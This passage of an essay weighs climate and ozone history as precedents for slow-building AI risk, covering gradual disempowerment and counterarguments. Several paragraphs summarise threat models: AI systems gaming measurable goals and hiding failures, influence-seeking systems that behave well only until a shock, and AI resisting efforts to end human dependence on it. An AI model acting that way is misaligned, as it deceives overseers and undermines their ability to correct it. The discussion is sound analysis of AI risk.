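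The method could succeed by casting doubt on global warming without disproving it. A few scientists were willing to treat real uncertainties, such as those about clouds, as reasons to doubt the whole conclusion. Think tanks published these scientists and put them in touch with reporters, who were used to quoting both sides of a dispute. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 and found that 53% gave roughly equal weight to human and natural causes. Few voters will support costly laws against a danger that experts seem to dispute. As late as January 2010, only 34% of Americans surveyed by Yale and George Mason universities thought most scientists agreed that global warming was happening.

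It is harder to say how much the industry campaigns delayed action. An essay in the magazine Asterisk criticises *Merchants of Doubt*, the 2010 book in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway told much of this story. The essay argues that the campaigns were a minor obstacle, because cutting emissions costs money now and brings benefits later, mostly to other people, and voters who accept the science have never been willing to pay much. The American record partly supports both views. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy, and it did not cite doubts about the science. But in 2001 President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge, along with cost, when he declined to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. Organised doubt probably delayed US action by years, but it can't explain why global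 emissions kept rising, because they rose fastest in China and India, where the American campaign had little influence.

### What governments did and what happened to emissions

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The countries that stayed in met their targets overall, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc. But developing countries had no targets, and most of the growth in emissions took place there. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country sets its own target. The agreement's goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

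Total carbon dioxide emissions in 2026 will be 51% above their 1990 level, according to HeadTopics' *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo* (2026). The Global Carbon Project, an international team of researchers, expects a record 43.3 billion tonnes, including emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Fossil fuels and cement account for 38.2 billion tonnes, 0.4% less than in 2025, according to the team's report in the Global Carbon Budget, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

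That would be the first fall in fossil emissions since the pandemic, but the estimate ranges from a 1.5% drop to a 0.6% rise. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the project, attributes about half of the fall to the war in Iran and the oil shock that followed, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026). Fossil emissions also fell in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998, 2009 and 2020, according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026). Each of those falls came during a disruption, and emissions then started growing again.

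Clean energy is a better reason for hope. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, and electricity from new onshore wind farms about 70% less. Governments did much to bring these costs down. Germany and others paid generous prices for solar power when it was still expensive, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded to meet the demand, cutting their costs as they grew. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that solar capacity has grown seven times faster since 2015 than the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assumed in its scenarios that year. Carbon Brief reports that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Until that growth offsets all of them,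 emissions will tend to keep rising.

### How much warming to expect

Each year UNEP estimates in its Emissions Gap Report how far the planet will warm by 2100 if governments merely continue their present policies, and how far if they also keep their pledges for the next decade or so. The last three editions, as PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) and the Mail & Guardian report them, give these figures:

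| Edition | Current policies | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Small changes in these numbers mean little. A change of method accounts for 0.1°C of the 2025 improvement. The outlook worsened in 2026 because the United States left the Paris Agreement and because researchers revised past emissions upwards (The Straits Times, *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*). UNEP estimates that warming would reach about 2.1°C if countries also met their long-term promises to reach net zero, the point at which they remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add.

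The change since Paris is larger. Policies in force in 2015 pointed to about 1°C more warming than today's do, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Some accounts make the progress look greater because they start from the upper end of what might have happened. E-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, for example, starts from the "as much as 5 degrees" of warming that scientists thought possible before the agreement. But the upper end under today's policies is also well above 2.8°C.

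Policy did not cause all of the 1°C improvement either. The Asterisk essay criticises RCP8.5, a widely used scenario, for assuming that coal use per person would grow sixfold by 2100. If some earlier forecasts assumed more coal use than was ever likely, part of the improvement since then comes only from correcting that mistake.

### Ignored, or partly addressed?

The 51% rise in emissions since 1990 supports the view that the world ignored the problem. According to the Asterisk essay, coal, oil and gas supplied about 90% of the world's energy in 1990 and supply 87% now. In 2026, UNEP declared that it was no longer possible to keep warming to 1.5°C or only slightly above it. Even the best path it assessed leads to a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Countries' pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15%. UNEP's director,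 Inger Andersen, said of the effort needed for 1.5°C, "We procrastinated" (*UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming*, 2026).

The argument that governments have partly addressed climate change rests on emissions trends. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2025, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Forty countries cut their fossil emissions while their economies grew, up from 22 in the earlier decade. Anne Olhoff, the chief scientific editor of the Emissions Gap Report, told Health Policy Watch in 2025 that countries were far better placed to step up their efforts than they had been ten years before.

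The slowdown is less impressive than it looks, partly because some of it comes from land use, where emissions fell by about a fifth between the two decades and estimates are least certain. Fossil emissions still grew by 0.9% a year, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026). Studies that compare emissions with what they would have been without a given policy provide more convincing evidence that policies have reduced emissions. UNEP reviewed more than 220 such studies and found that electricity policies had cut that sector's emissions by 9% on average. Carbon taxes and trading schemes had cut emissions by 5 to 13%, though the results varied widely with their design. These cuts are far smaller than those UNEP says are necessary.

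Slowing the growth of emissions also helps less than it would with most kinds of pollution. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the total emitted so far. If emissions stopped growing, the planet would still warm by around 0.1°C every five years at the present rate. Countries would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero to stop the warming, and remove carbon dioxide from the air to reverse it. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C of warming would require removing about 320 billion tonnes this century. New removal technologies, as distinct from planting trees, now remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

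The emissions and temperature figures support the first view, and the figures for technology and expected warming support the second. The two views conflict only if "addressed" means "solved". Governments made the worst outcomes less likely but did not do enough to stop the warming.

### Where climate change falls on the six steps

Callendar had measured the warming by 1938, although few believed him, and Keeling's measurements had clearly shown by the early 1960s that carbon dioxide was rising. In 1979, experts understood the cause well enough to give a sound estimate of the danger. Leaders had accepted the danger, at least on paper, by 1992. Public belief grew unevenly, and almost twenty years later many people in the United States were still unsure what scientists thought. The Kyoto Protocol's binding limits took effect in 2005 and covered only part of the world's emissions. The long delay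 came after experts had understood the problem, and most of it came after governments had formally accepted that they should act.

Whether governments acted in time depends on what they were trying to prevent. If the danger began at 1.5°C, they had 47 years between the Charney report and UNEP's statement that the limit was out of reach, and they did not act in time. But diplomats chose 1.5°C as a target, and no abrupt change is known to begin exactly there. Warming of 4°C, meanwhile, now looks much less likely than it did in 2015. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would cause irreversible change in the great ice sheets, Arctic permafrost or the Atlantic currents that keep northern Europe mild, so it may be decades before anyone can say whether the response came soon enough.

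## The view that slow disasters are a precedent for AI risk

Greenhouse gas emissions kept growing for decades after governments agreed they were dangerous. Some people who worry about AI see this as a precedent. They expect harm from AI to build up through many small steps, as warming did, and to become irreversible before any disaster forces governments to act.

The argument is strongest when it starts from ordinary decisions. A company replaces some of its staff with AI, or a ministry lets AI draft its regulations, and the step looks acceptable at the time. The benefits to the company or ministry are immediate, while most of the harm comes later and falls on other people. Everyone gets used to the change and compares the next one with the new situation rather than the original one. The harm can therefore become irreversible without any event that would make people stop.

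A slow AI disaster could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in what AI can do. It could also happen even if people saw the danger, as with ozone depletion and climate change, whose causes scientists understood early.

### Creeping environmental problems

Ozone depletion and climate change are both slow harms. Michael Glantz, in *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin*, groups them with acid rain, deforestation and the build-up of nuclear waste. Each of these problems is hardly worse today than it was yesterday, so on any given day nobody has a new reason to behave differently.

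Glantz describes a series of thresholds much like the six steps between the first trace of a harm and its prevention. Officials who want to stall at one of them can usually find something in the scientific literature to justify the delay. Some officials are also what he calls "risk makers", whose decisions endanger others but not themselves, such as a politician in the capital who loses little by letting the desert advance on a distant village.

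Glantz's main case is the Aral Sea in Central Asia, which was the world's fourth-largest lake in the late 1950s. Soviet planners diverted its two rivers to irrigate cotton, and by the late 1970s one of them, the Syr Darya, no longer reached the lake. In about three decades the water level fell by about 15 metres and the lake lost half its area. *CEPs and the Aral region*, a later part of his chapter, gives the yearly fish catch as 43,430 tonnes in 1960, 17,400 in 1970 and zero in 1980.

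Soviet scientists described the risks in their journals from the 1960s on, and in 1965 the government passed a resolution to protect the fishery. But the government gave priority to cotton. Some decision makers thought the lake had little value, and others expected new water from a scheme to divert Siberian rivers. Even the lake's strongest defenders underestimated how fast and how far the damage would spread.

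The drying of the Aral Sea is good evidence that people will let a slow harm grow when they profit from it and others suffer, but it does little to show that people overlook gradual change. It is also a weak guide to how democracies behave, because the Soviet government did not allow organised opposition. *Aral Sea Demise as a Dry Run for Climate Change* (2012) draws from the case a "law of delayed response", that societies' responses tend to lag behind worsening conditions. The first CFC bans are a counterexample, because they came before anyone had measured ozone loss. Also, a delay is fatal only if it lasts longer than the warning time.

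Glantz himself points out that if people stop a change early enough, it never appears on anyone's list of environmental problems. A list of creeping problems therefore consists mostly of failures. This is a reason for caution about using any of them as precedents, because we can learn from such a list how slow harms get out of hand, but not how often they do.

### How harm from AI could build up

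The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one way in a blog post, *What failure looks like* (2019). He points out that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for goals they can't. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it makes measurable goals much easier to reach but helps far less with the others.

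Police forces, for example, want less crime, but they can count only complaints and reported crimes. An AI system rewarded for lowering those numbers may at first improve patrols, and later also discourage complaints and hide failures. For a while people notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to find the tricks too, and they can judge that AI only by some other easy measure. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

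In one respect this would be worse than the ozone and climate cases, because in Christiano's account the systems that cause the harm also produce many of the reports people would use to detect it. CFC producers could dispute the readings from Halley Bay, but they couldn't alter them.

He adds a more violent possibility, in which training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only because that is the best way to get it. They would make themselves useful until a shock such as a war or serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from many systems failing together. Smaller failures would come first, and engineers would fix them. If they do this well, the world may never get a medium-sized *warning shot*, an event bad enough to make the larger danger clear but short of a global catastrophe.

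Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also ends with a shock, but it doesn't require AI systems that seek influence. Instead, small disruptions spread through the links between markets, governments and armed forces, and amplify one another. Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, propaganda and fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into networks through people's refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

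But a blackout on three continents is a large shock, so the scenario is a better illustration of how AI might weaken a society than of how small a shock could then cause its collapse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose much of their influence over economies, states and cultures without a sudden shock, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. All three serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of them can run without human work and cooperation. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, they will stop depending on people, who will then lose much of their influence.

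In the United States, workers have received roughly 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their labour. A firm that keeps human workers and managers when AI is cheaper and faster will lose customers to firms that switch. If most firms switch and nobody redistributes the gains, wages shrink and businesses have less reason to make things for people.

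States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so a government that mistreats them too badly risks a revolt that its soldiers may refuse to put down. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could become just as independent of its people. If it also automated its police, it would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders.

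Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas needed people to spread them and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This safeguard weakens once AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies will now adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting.

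### One path, step by step

These mechanisms are easier to judge in a concrete sequence. Suppose AI keeps improving and a prosperous democracy makes the following changes over twenty or thirty years.

1. An insurance company lets AI handle its claims and lays off most of its claims staff. Premiums fall, and its rivals have to do the same or lose customers.
2. Other industries follow. Workers' share of national income drops from 60% to 30%, but the economy grows so fast that most people are still better off than their parents were.
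3. Young people stop training for professions that they expect AI to take over. Employers then struggle to find qualified people and automate more.
4. The government can no longer live on income tax, so it taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every household an allowance. Voters are pleased. Most of them now receive more from the state than they pay in.
5. Rival countries are automating their administrations and armies, and the government does so too in order to keep up. Services improve and crime falls. There are few officials or soldiers left who could refuse an order.
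6. Someone proposes strict limits on AI. The companies that pay most of the taxes lobby against them, and most people hear about the proposal from AI systems that those companies run. It would also reduce the allowance. It fails.
7. Years later the government cuts the allowance and gives farmland and electricity to data centres. People object, but a strike would halt nothing and the automated police have no sympathy with them.

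People could defend each of the first six steps on its merits, and nobody in the story plots to take power. The harm becomes obvious at the seventh step, but by then people have lost most of their ability to resist it. They lost that ability while incomes were rising and services were improving.

One part of society can correct another, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence also runs the other way. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. The allowance in step 4 solves the economic problem, but it makes households depend on the state continuing to look after them.

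That is the weakest step in the sequence. Governments need votes as well as taxes, so cheaper labour doesn't by itself make elections meaningless. Pensioners in most rich democracies do little paid work and receive a lot of public money, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work and on human police. Nobody has seen what happens when a state needs almost none of its citizens. They also expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice on what to legislate and even on what the law is. That is possible, but it is a further assumption.

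People might also keep their influence by owning shares in the AI companies. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who compares such owners to the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The example supports their case only for the relative kind, because the aristocrats lost power but many of their descendants are still comfortable.

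### When it becomes too late

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating work to AI on a large scale to hiring 100 billion employees who together are far more powerful than the people who hired them. At some point the people can no longer reverse the arrangement, because almost everyone doing any work, AI systems included, opposes it.

Climate change is hard to reverse because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Dependence on AI would instead last because companies and states could not function without it, and perhaps because the AI systems themselves would resist attempts to end it. Climate history is good evidence that people delay action when the gains from delay come now and the harms fall later on others. It is much weaker evidence that the results of delay would be permanent in the case of AI, so that claim needs a separate argument.

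The process might not be slow in the ordinary sense either. In the comments under his post, Christiano called its account of gradual drift misleading in one way. He had described the stage when people could still have prevented the catastrophe, but to an onlooker that stage "could be pretty brief". He guessed that about a year might separate it from an open takeover. Kulveit and colleagues quote a longer estimate from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts a 50% chance on people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI and dying out as a result. He thinks they would most likely cede control in the 2030s, and that the last of them would die in the 2040s. These are personal guesses, but they show that people who call these scenarios gradual may be thinking of a few years.

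Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, doubted in the same discussion that a halfway state would last. He argued that if people still have AI systems that mostly do what they want, they will use them to build better ones and undo the damage, for example by reversing the manipulation of social media users. If they can no longer do that, he thought they would soon lose whatever control they had left. Tom Davidson's reply to Kulveit and colleagues, that people can handle gradual problems as they emerge, is similar to Shulman's more hopeful case.

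Shulman's argument assumes that people with helpful AI would agree on what needs repair, but in the sequence above they don't. At step 6, an AI system that faithfully served each voter might well advise voting to keep the allowance.

### Does gradual change escape notice?

The usual illustration is the story of the boiling frog, which UC Davis retells in an article on the psychology of warming. In the story, a frog that lands in boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that heats up slowly stays until it dies. Kasirzadeh calls her hypothesis a boiling frog scenario.

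Physiologists have tested the story that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it dies. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz found that a normal frog tried to escape once the water reached about 25°C, and that only a frog whose brain he had removed sat still until it died. Three years later another German researcher, Heinzmann, reported that even normal frogs stayed put if he heated them slowly enough, by less than 0.2°C a minute, compared with almost 4°C a minute in Goltz's experiment. Modern biologists mostly reject the story. Victor Hutchison of the University of Oklahoma, who studied how reptiles and amphibians tolerate heat, said in 2002 that a frog in water warming by about 1°C a minute becomes more and more active and tries to get out.

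The story of the boiling frog is probably false, and it wouldn't matter much if it were true. A frog has to feel the heat for itself, but in a society a few people can measure a gradual change and warn everyone else.

The evidence about people is better. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion posts by Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that time of year in 1981–1990. People commented more when cold weather was unusually cold or hot, humid weather was unusually hot. But they commented less where temperatures had differed from the 1981–1990 average in the same way year after year. After about five years of this,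 a cold spell 3°C below that average attracted no extra comment. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

People still minded the new temperatures long after they had stopped commenting on them. The researchers used software to score how positive or negative the language was in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years.

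A baseline that moves like this can hide a steady trend. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees a year and people compare it with the weather *k* years earlier, they perceive a change of about *r* × *k* degrees, however long the warming has lasted. If the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and people remember the last five years, they perceive a change of 0.25°C after ten years and the same change after eighty, when the real warming is 4°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the baseline to climate projections with high emissions, and calculated that Americans would find the weather cooler than they expected in 26% of years, even as the country warmed over the century.

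The study measures what people talk about, not what they believe. Someone can stop posting about hot summers and still believe the climate is changing because they have read about it. The posts cover less than three years, and the researchers inferred the fading by comparing places and times of year with different temperature histories, rather than by following the same people as they adjusted.

The way a trend is presented also affects how large people think its impact is. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed people graphs of conditions in a town. One group saw temperatures, which fluctuated but changed gradually over time, and another saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both sets of data. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data rated the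 impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This means a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, the lake group even thought the temperature had changed more than the other group did, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. A follow-up with 398 people suggested that this happens because yes-or-no data give the illusion of a sudden break, even when the underlying change is gradual. The main result also held in an experiment with 247 people that used real lake and temperature records.

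These experiments compare two ways of showing a trend, so they don't show that people miss gradual trends altogether. Nor does a higher rating on a questionnaire mean that someone would vote for action or accept a tax. But the difference may help explain why the ozone hole alarmed so many people, since the word "hole" describes a continuously varying quantity in yes-or-no terms.

The public probably reacts weakly to slow trends, but neither set of findings covers experts, who raised the alarm early about both ozone and the climate. The findings are also hard to apply to AI, because people lose sight of the starting point only if the change outlasts their memory, which for weather seems to last two to eight years. Workers whose industry switches to AI within three years will remember what it was like before. Adjustment could help hide a loss of influence that took thirty years, but hardly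 one that took the year or so that Christiano had in mind.

Defenders of the precedent don't need this premise. In the sequence above, people could remember clearly how things used to be and still prefer the allowance. The argument only requires that they disagree about whether the change is bad, and during a long boom many of them would have good reasons to think it isn't.

### Can anyone test the claim that society is weakening?

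Scientists who studied ozone and the climate measured the chlorine and carbon dioxide accumulating in the air, knew how each did its damage, and made forecasts that others could check. Nobody has a unit for measuring a society's resilience, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later work and treats the search for early warning signals as an open question. Her chart also allows for partial recoveries along the way. Her hypothesis would explain a collapse after years of trouble with AI, but if no collapse came, the threshold might still lie further ahead. Until someone says where the threshold is, no observation short of the final outcome could count against the hypothesis.

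Her comparison with greenhouse gases doesn't help here. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a car or a power plant, so scientists can add the tonnes up. Job losses, propaganda and hacking have no common measure. Whether they lead to collapse depends on how strongly each makes the others worse, which we can't learn from greenhouse gases.

Kasirzadeh also considers a related objection, that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the complexity is realistic and shows regulators what they need to monitor, and she proposes computer simulations to refine and validate the hypothesis. Simulations could show that collapse follows from certain assumptions about how the harms interact. But critics doubt those assumptions, so researchers would first have to estimate them from real events, for example by measuring how much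 a large cyberattack reduces trust in government.

A fairer comparison might be with the later stages of climate harm. Physicists can estimate how much warming will follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but nobody knows how much warming would bring down a government or start a war. People take those dangers seriously anyway, but they start from a well-tested account of the warming, and the accumulative hypothesis has no starting point as solid.

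*Gradual Disempowerment* is easier to test because its argument consists of steps that can be tested separately. If AI comes to do a large part of all work and workers still receive about 60% of national income, the economic argument is wrong at its first step. People can already examine the comparison with rentier states. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so income from outside the workforce doesn't always make a government unaccountable. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so their example doesn't show whether a government would stay accountable if it no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

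Disempowerment is hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues define it as the inability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and they judge institutions by their ability to give people what they want. But they acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. If a culture produced largely by AI taught people to want whatever the economy and the state happened to provide, people would say in a survey that they were content even though they had no influence. It would therefore be more useful to track things that don't depend on people's opinions, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which is one indicator Kulveit and colleagues propose.

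## The view that slow harms are noticed and dealt with

In the scenario of step-by-step automation, a democracy gives up its power to resist over twenty or thirty years, and nobody stops it. Some people who study AI find this hard to believe. They argue that when a danger takes decades to develop, people have time to study it and more reason to fix it as it gets worse. Ozone depletion and global warming partly support their argument, since scientists identified both well before the worst harm.

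A simple rule captures the argument. People act against a danger when

p × H > C

Here *p* is how likely they think the harm is, *H* is how much of it they would suffer themselves, and *C* is what it would cost them to act. In a slow-moving catastrophe, *p* rises as evidence accumulates and *H* rises as the damage grows. Eventually the left side should exceed the right. If that happens early enough before the point of no return, people will prevent the catastrophe.

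The argument can fail at any of the three terms. Evidence may lag behind the harm and keep *p* low. *H* may stay small for the people who make the decisions. *C* may also grow if people come to depend on whatever is harming them.

### Time to learn

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes from a couple of days' thinking, applies this reasoning to the slow loss of human influence to AI. He concludes that most of the work on this problem can wait, because people would have time to watch it unfold, would come to understand it much better than anyone can today, and could use advanced AI to help fix it. He wants people to work now on the danger of a takeover by AI systems, or a coup by people who control them, because either might become apparent only when it was too late to respond, and someone powerful would be pushing to make it happen.

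He also expects the incentives to be strong. If everyone were losing power, heads of government and of AI companies would be losing it too. Only a few dozen people control the leading companies and countries. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. Ordinary economics would also help, because people would still own most of the capital, and if AI systems ever earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

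This reasoning is much more convincing for the few dozen people at the top than for everyone else. Davidson accepts this, and finds it plausible that most people would lose their influence while a small elite kept theirs. He doubts that the elite would lose control too if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. He guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend). If only the elite kept their influence, *H* in the rule above would be low for the people who could act. They might notice what was happening to everyone else and see no reason to stop it.

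### Would people take a clear danger seriously?

Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who gave AI a 90% chance of being safe without additional intervention, judges a problem by how bad it is and how clear it is that the problem is real. Bias in AI systems is clearly real. He argues that companies deploy biased systems anyway because the benefit of using them outweighs the harm, and that nobody pretends the bias has gone away. The long-term dangers would be very bad, but it is not clear that they are real. If they are, better evidence should appear, and Shah expects people to take the problem seriously when it does. He asked a critic whether anybody would ignore or hide compelling evidence that any AI system above a certain size would kill everyone.

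The critic worried that AI researchers like quick fixes. For instance, when a new kind of image generator produced strikingly good pictures, the field largely stopped using an older measure on which these generators scored badly, even though they were failing to produce whole classes of images. Shah replied that the researchers probably wanted attractive pictures and didn't much need variety. He said he would find the worry more convincing if a quick fix had done serious damage in the real world.

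Others objected that one reckless developer would be enough to cause a disaster, and that people who dismiss today's evidence will dismiss tomorrow's. Shah agreed that the first objection is stronger if AI advances suddenly, which he does not expect. On the second, he thought the evidence so far was weak, so he could infer little from people's reaction to it about how they would treat strong evidence.

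Climate change is a test of this view, because emissions kept rising for decades after governments had accepted, by 1992, that it was dangerous. But Shah distinguishes harm to decision-makers from harm to society. The directors of an oil company suffer only a tiny share of the harm from the warming they cause, whereas an AI system that killed everyone would kill its developers too. His argument is therefore fairly strong for a decisive catastrophe, provided that convincing evidence arrives in time, though Davidson fears that it won't for this kind of danger. The argument is weaker for an accumulative catastrophe, because each company would cause only a small part of the harm and other people would suffer most of it.

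### Caution without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021) argues that people often grow cautious without a single event persuading them. She was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no "fire alarm" for AI, meaning a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act together. Grace doesn't predict an alarm either, but she thinks people seldom need one. In her experience, when a room begins to smell of smoke, someone asks whether the others smell it too, another person sniffs the air, and a third gets up to look. Each says how worried they are, and the group's concern grows or fades depending on what they find.

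She sees the same pattern in public dangers. The closest thing she found to an alarm about ozone was a 1976 US National Academy of Sciences report supporting the theory that CFCs destroy it. Several countries then banned some uses of CFCs, but a smaller group had already been investigating for years. In biology, a few scientists became worried about certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, before biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. Other scientists opposed them to the end. Even after the bombing of Hiroshima, which looks more like an alarm, Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

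Grace admits that her account of ozone is based on a quick look at Wikipedia and that she knows little about the nuclear case. She also concedes that people act less cautiously when others are watching, because they don't want to look frightened. She thinks this slows the growth of concern but doesn't stop it.

The first CFC bans fit Grace's account well, since they came before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The Montreal Protocol fits it less well, because delegates adopted it two years after scientists announced the ozone hole, a discovery that Susan Solomon believes won over many countries. Two of Grace's other examples, climate change and Covid, prompted a great deal of caution and still did enormous harm. Her argument refutes the idea that people do nothing until an alarm sounds, but it doesn't establish whether they do enough. A process that she considers biased towards calm could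 easily use up a short warning time.

### Sleepwalk bias

People who forecast a disaster tend to forget that others will try to prevent it. The philosopher Stefan Schubert called this tendency "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to fail to head off a revolution, and many predictions that resources would run out ignored the efforts people would make to find more.

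Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will change it. The second is that forecasters blur the line between predicting what they expect to happen and warning what will happen if nobody acts. They may have good reason to do so, because a warning that assumes nobody will act frightens few people when everyone knows somebody will. A flat prediction of disaster may be more effective, and if it prompts enough action, it will turn out to be false.

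James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 projected too much warming, partly because governments later limited CFCs. Forecasters also err in the other direction, as the defenders of the Aral Sea did. One reader of Schubert's essay cited the First World War, which diplomats had more than a month to prevent, and the 2008 financial crisis.

Another reader mentioned the cartoonist Scott Adams's bolder "Law of Slow Moving Disasters", which holds that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Adams cites the famines that Thomas Malthus feared, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the American public debt. These are poor examples. Malthus said that the population would outgrow its food supply if nothing else checked its growth, and the debt was still growing when Adams wrote. Schubert distanced himself from the law. He claims only that people expect sleepwalking more often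 than it happens, which he offers as one reason to be less pessimistic.

Nobody in the discussion had the numbers needed to support even that modest claim. Schubert also listed conditions under which people probably do sleepwalk into disaster. The danger may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or fail to hold voters' attention. Conflict may prevent cooperation, each party may leave the work to others, or the problem may be technically harder than anyone thought. He placed climate change under two of these conditions and suggested that advanced AI might fall under another, because people may not be able to tell whether the catastrophe is coming. He therefore gives a reason to discount gloomy forecasts in general but accepts that AI may be an exception.

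### Which harms are missing from the record

One reader told Schubert that the proper test would be a representative sample of past warnings, but that such a sample would be hard to assemble. The difficulty is selection bias, because we can list only the slow harms that somebody noticed, so every list will suggest that people eventually notice slow harms.

Lists of past slow harms leave out the ones nobody noticed, and Glantz's point about creeping problems was that they leave out early successes too. An invented example shows how badly these two gaps can mislead. Suppose there have been 100 slow harms, of which societies caught 60 early, caught 25 late and never noticed 15. Historians write about all 25 late cases but only about 6 of the early successes, because averted disasters make dull stories. Late responses then make up 81% of the 31 cases on their list, although societies caught most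 of the 100 harms early. The list includes none of the 15 unnoticed harms. A reader would underestimate how quickly people respond to slow harms and overestimate how reliably they notice them.

The same error once reassured people at British asbestos factories. In the 1980s, workers told David Gee, then a trade union safety adviser, about former colleagues who had worked there for twenty or thirty years and still came to the annual pensioners' party. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because it overlooks the workers whom asbestos had killed. To find out how dangerous the factories were, someone had to trace everyone who had worked in them, including the dead.

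Nobody can trace all slow harms in that way. A success can also look like a false alarm. Schubert counts the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers at the start of 2000, among the disasters that could have happened if nobody had acted. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to a study of environmental hazards mentions the same bug as a possible false alarm. In both accounts people worried, acted and saw no catastrophe, and the accounts differ only about what would have happened otherwise.

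### A hundred years of asbestos

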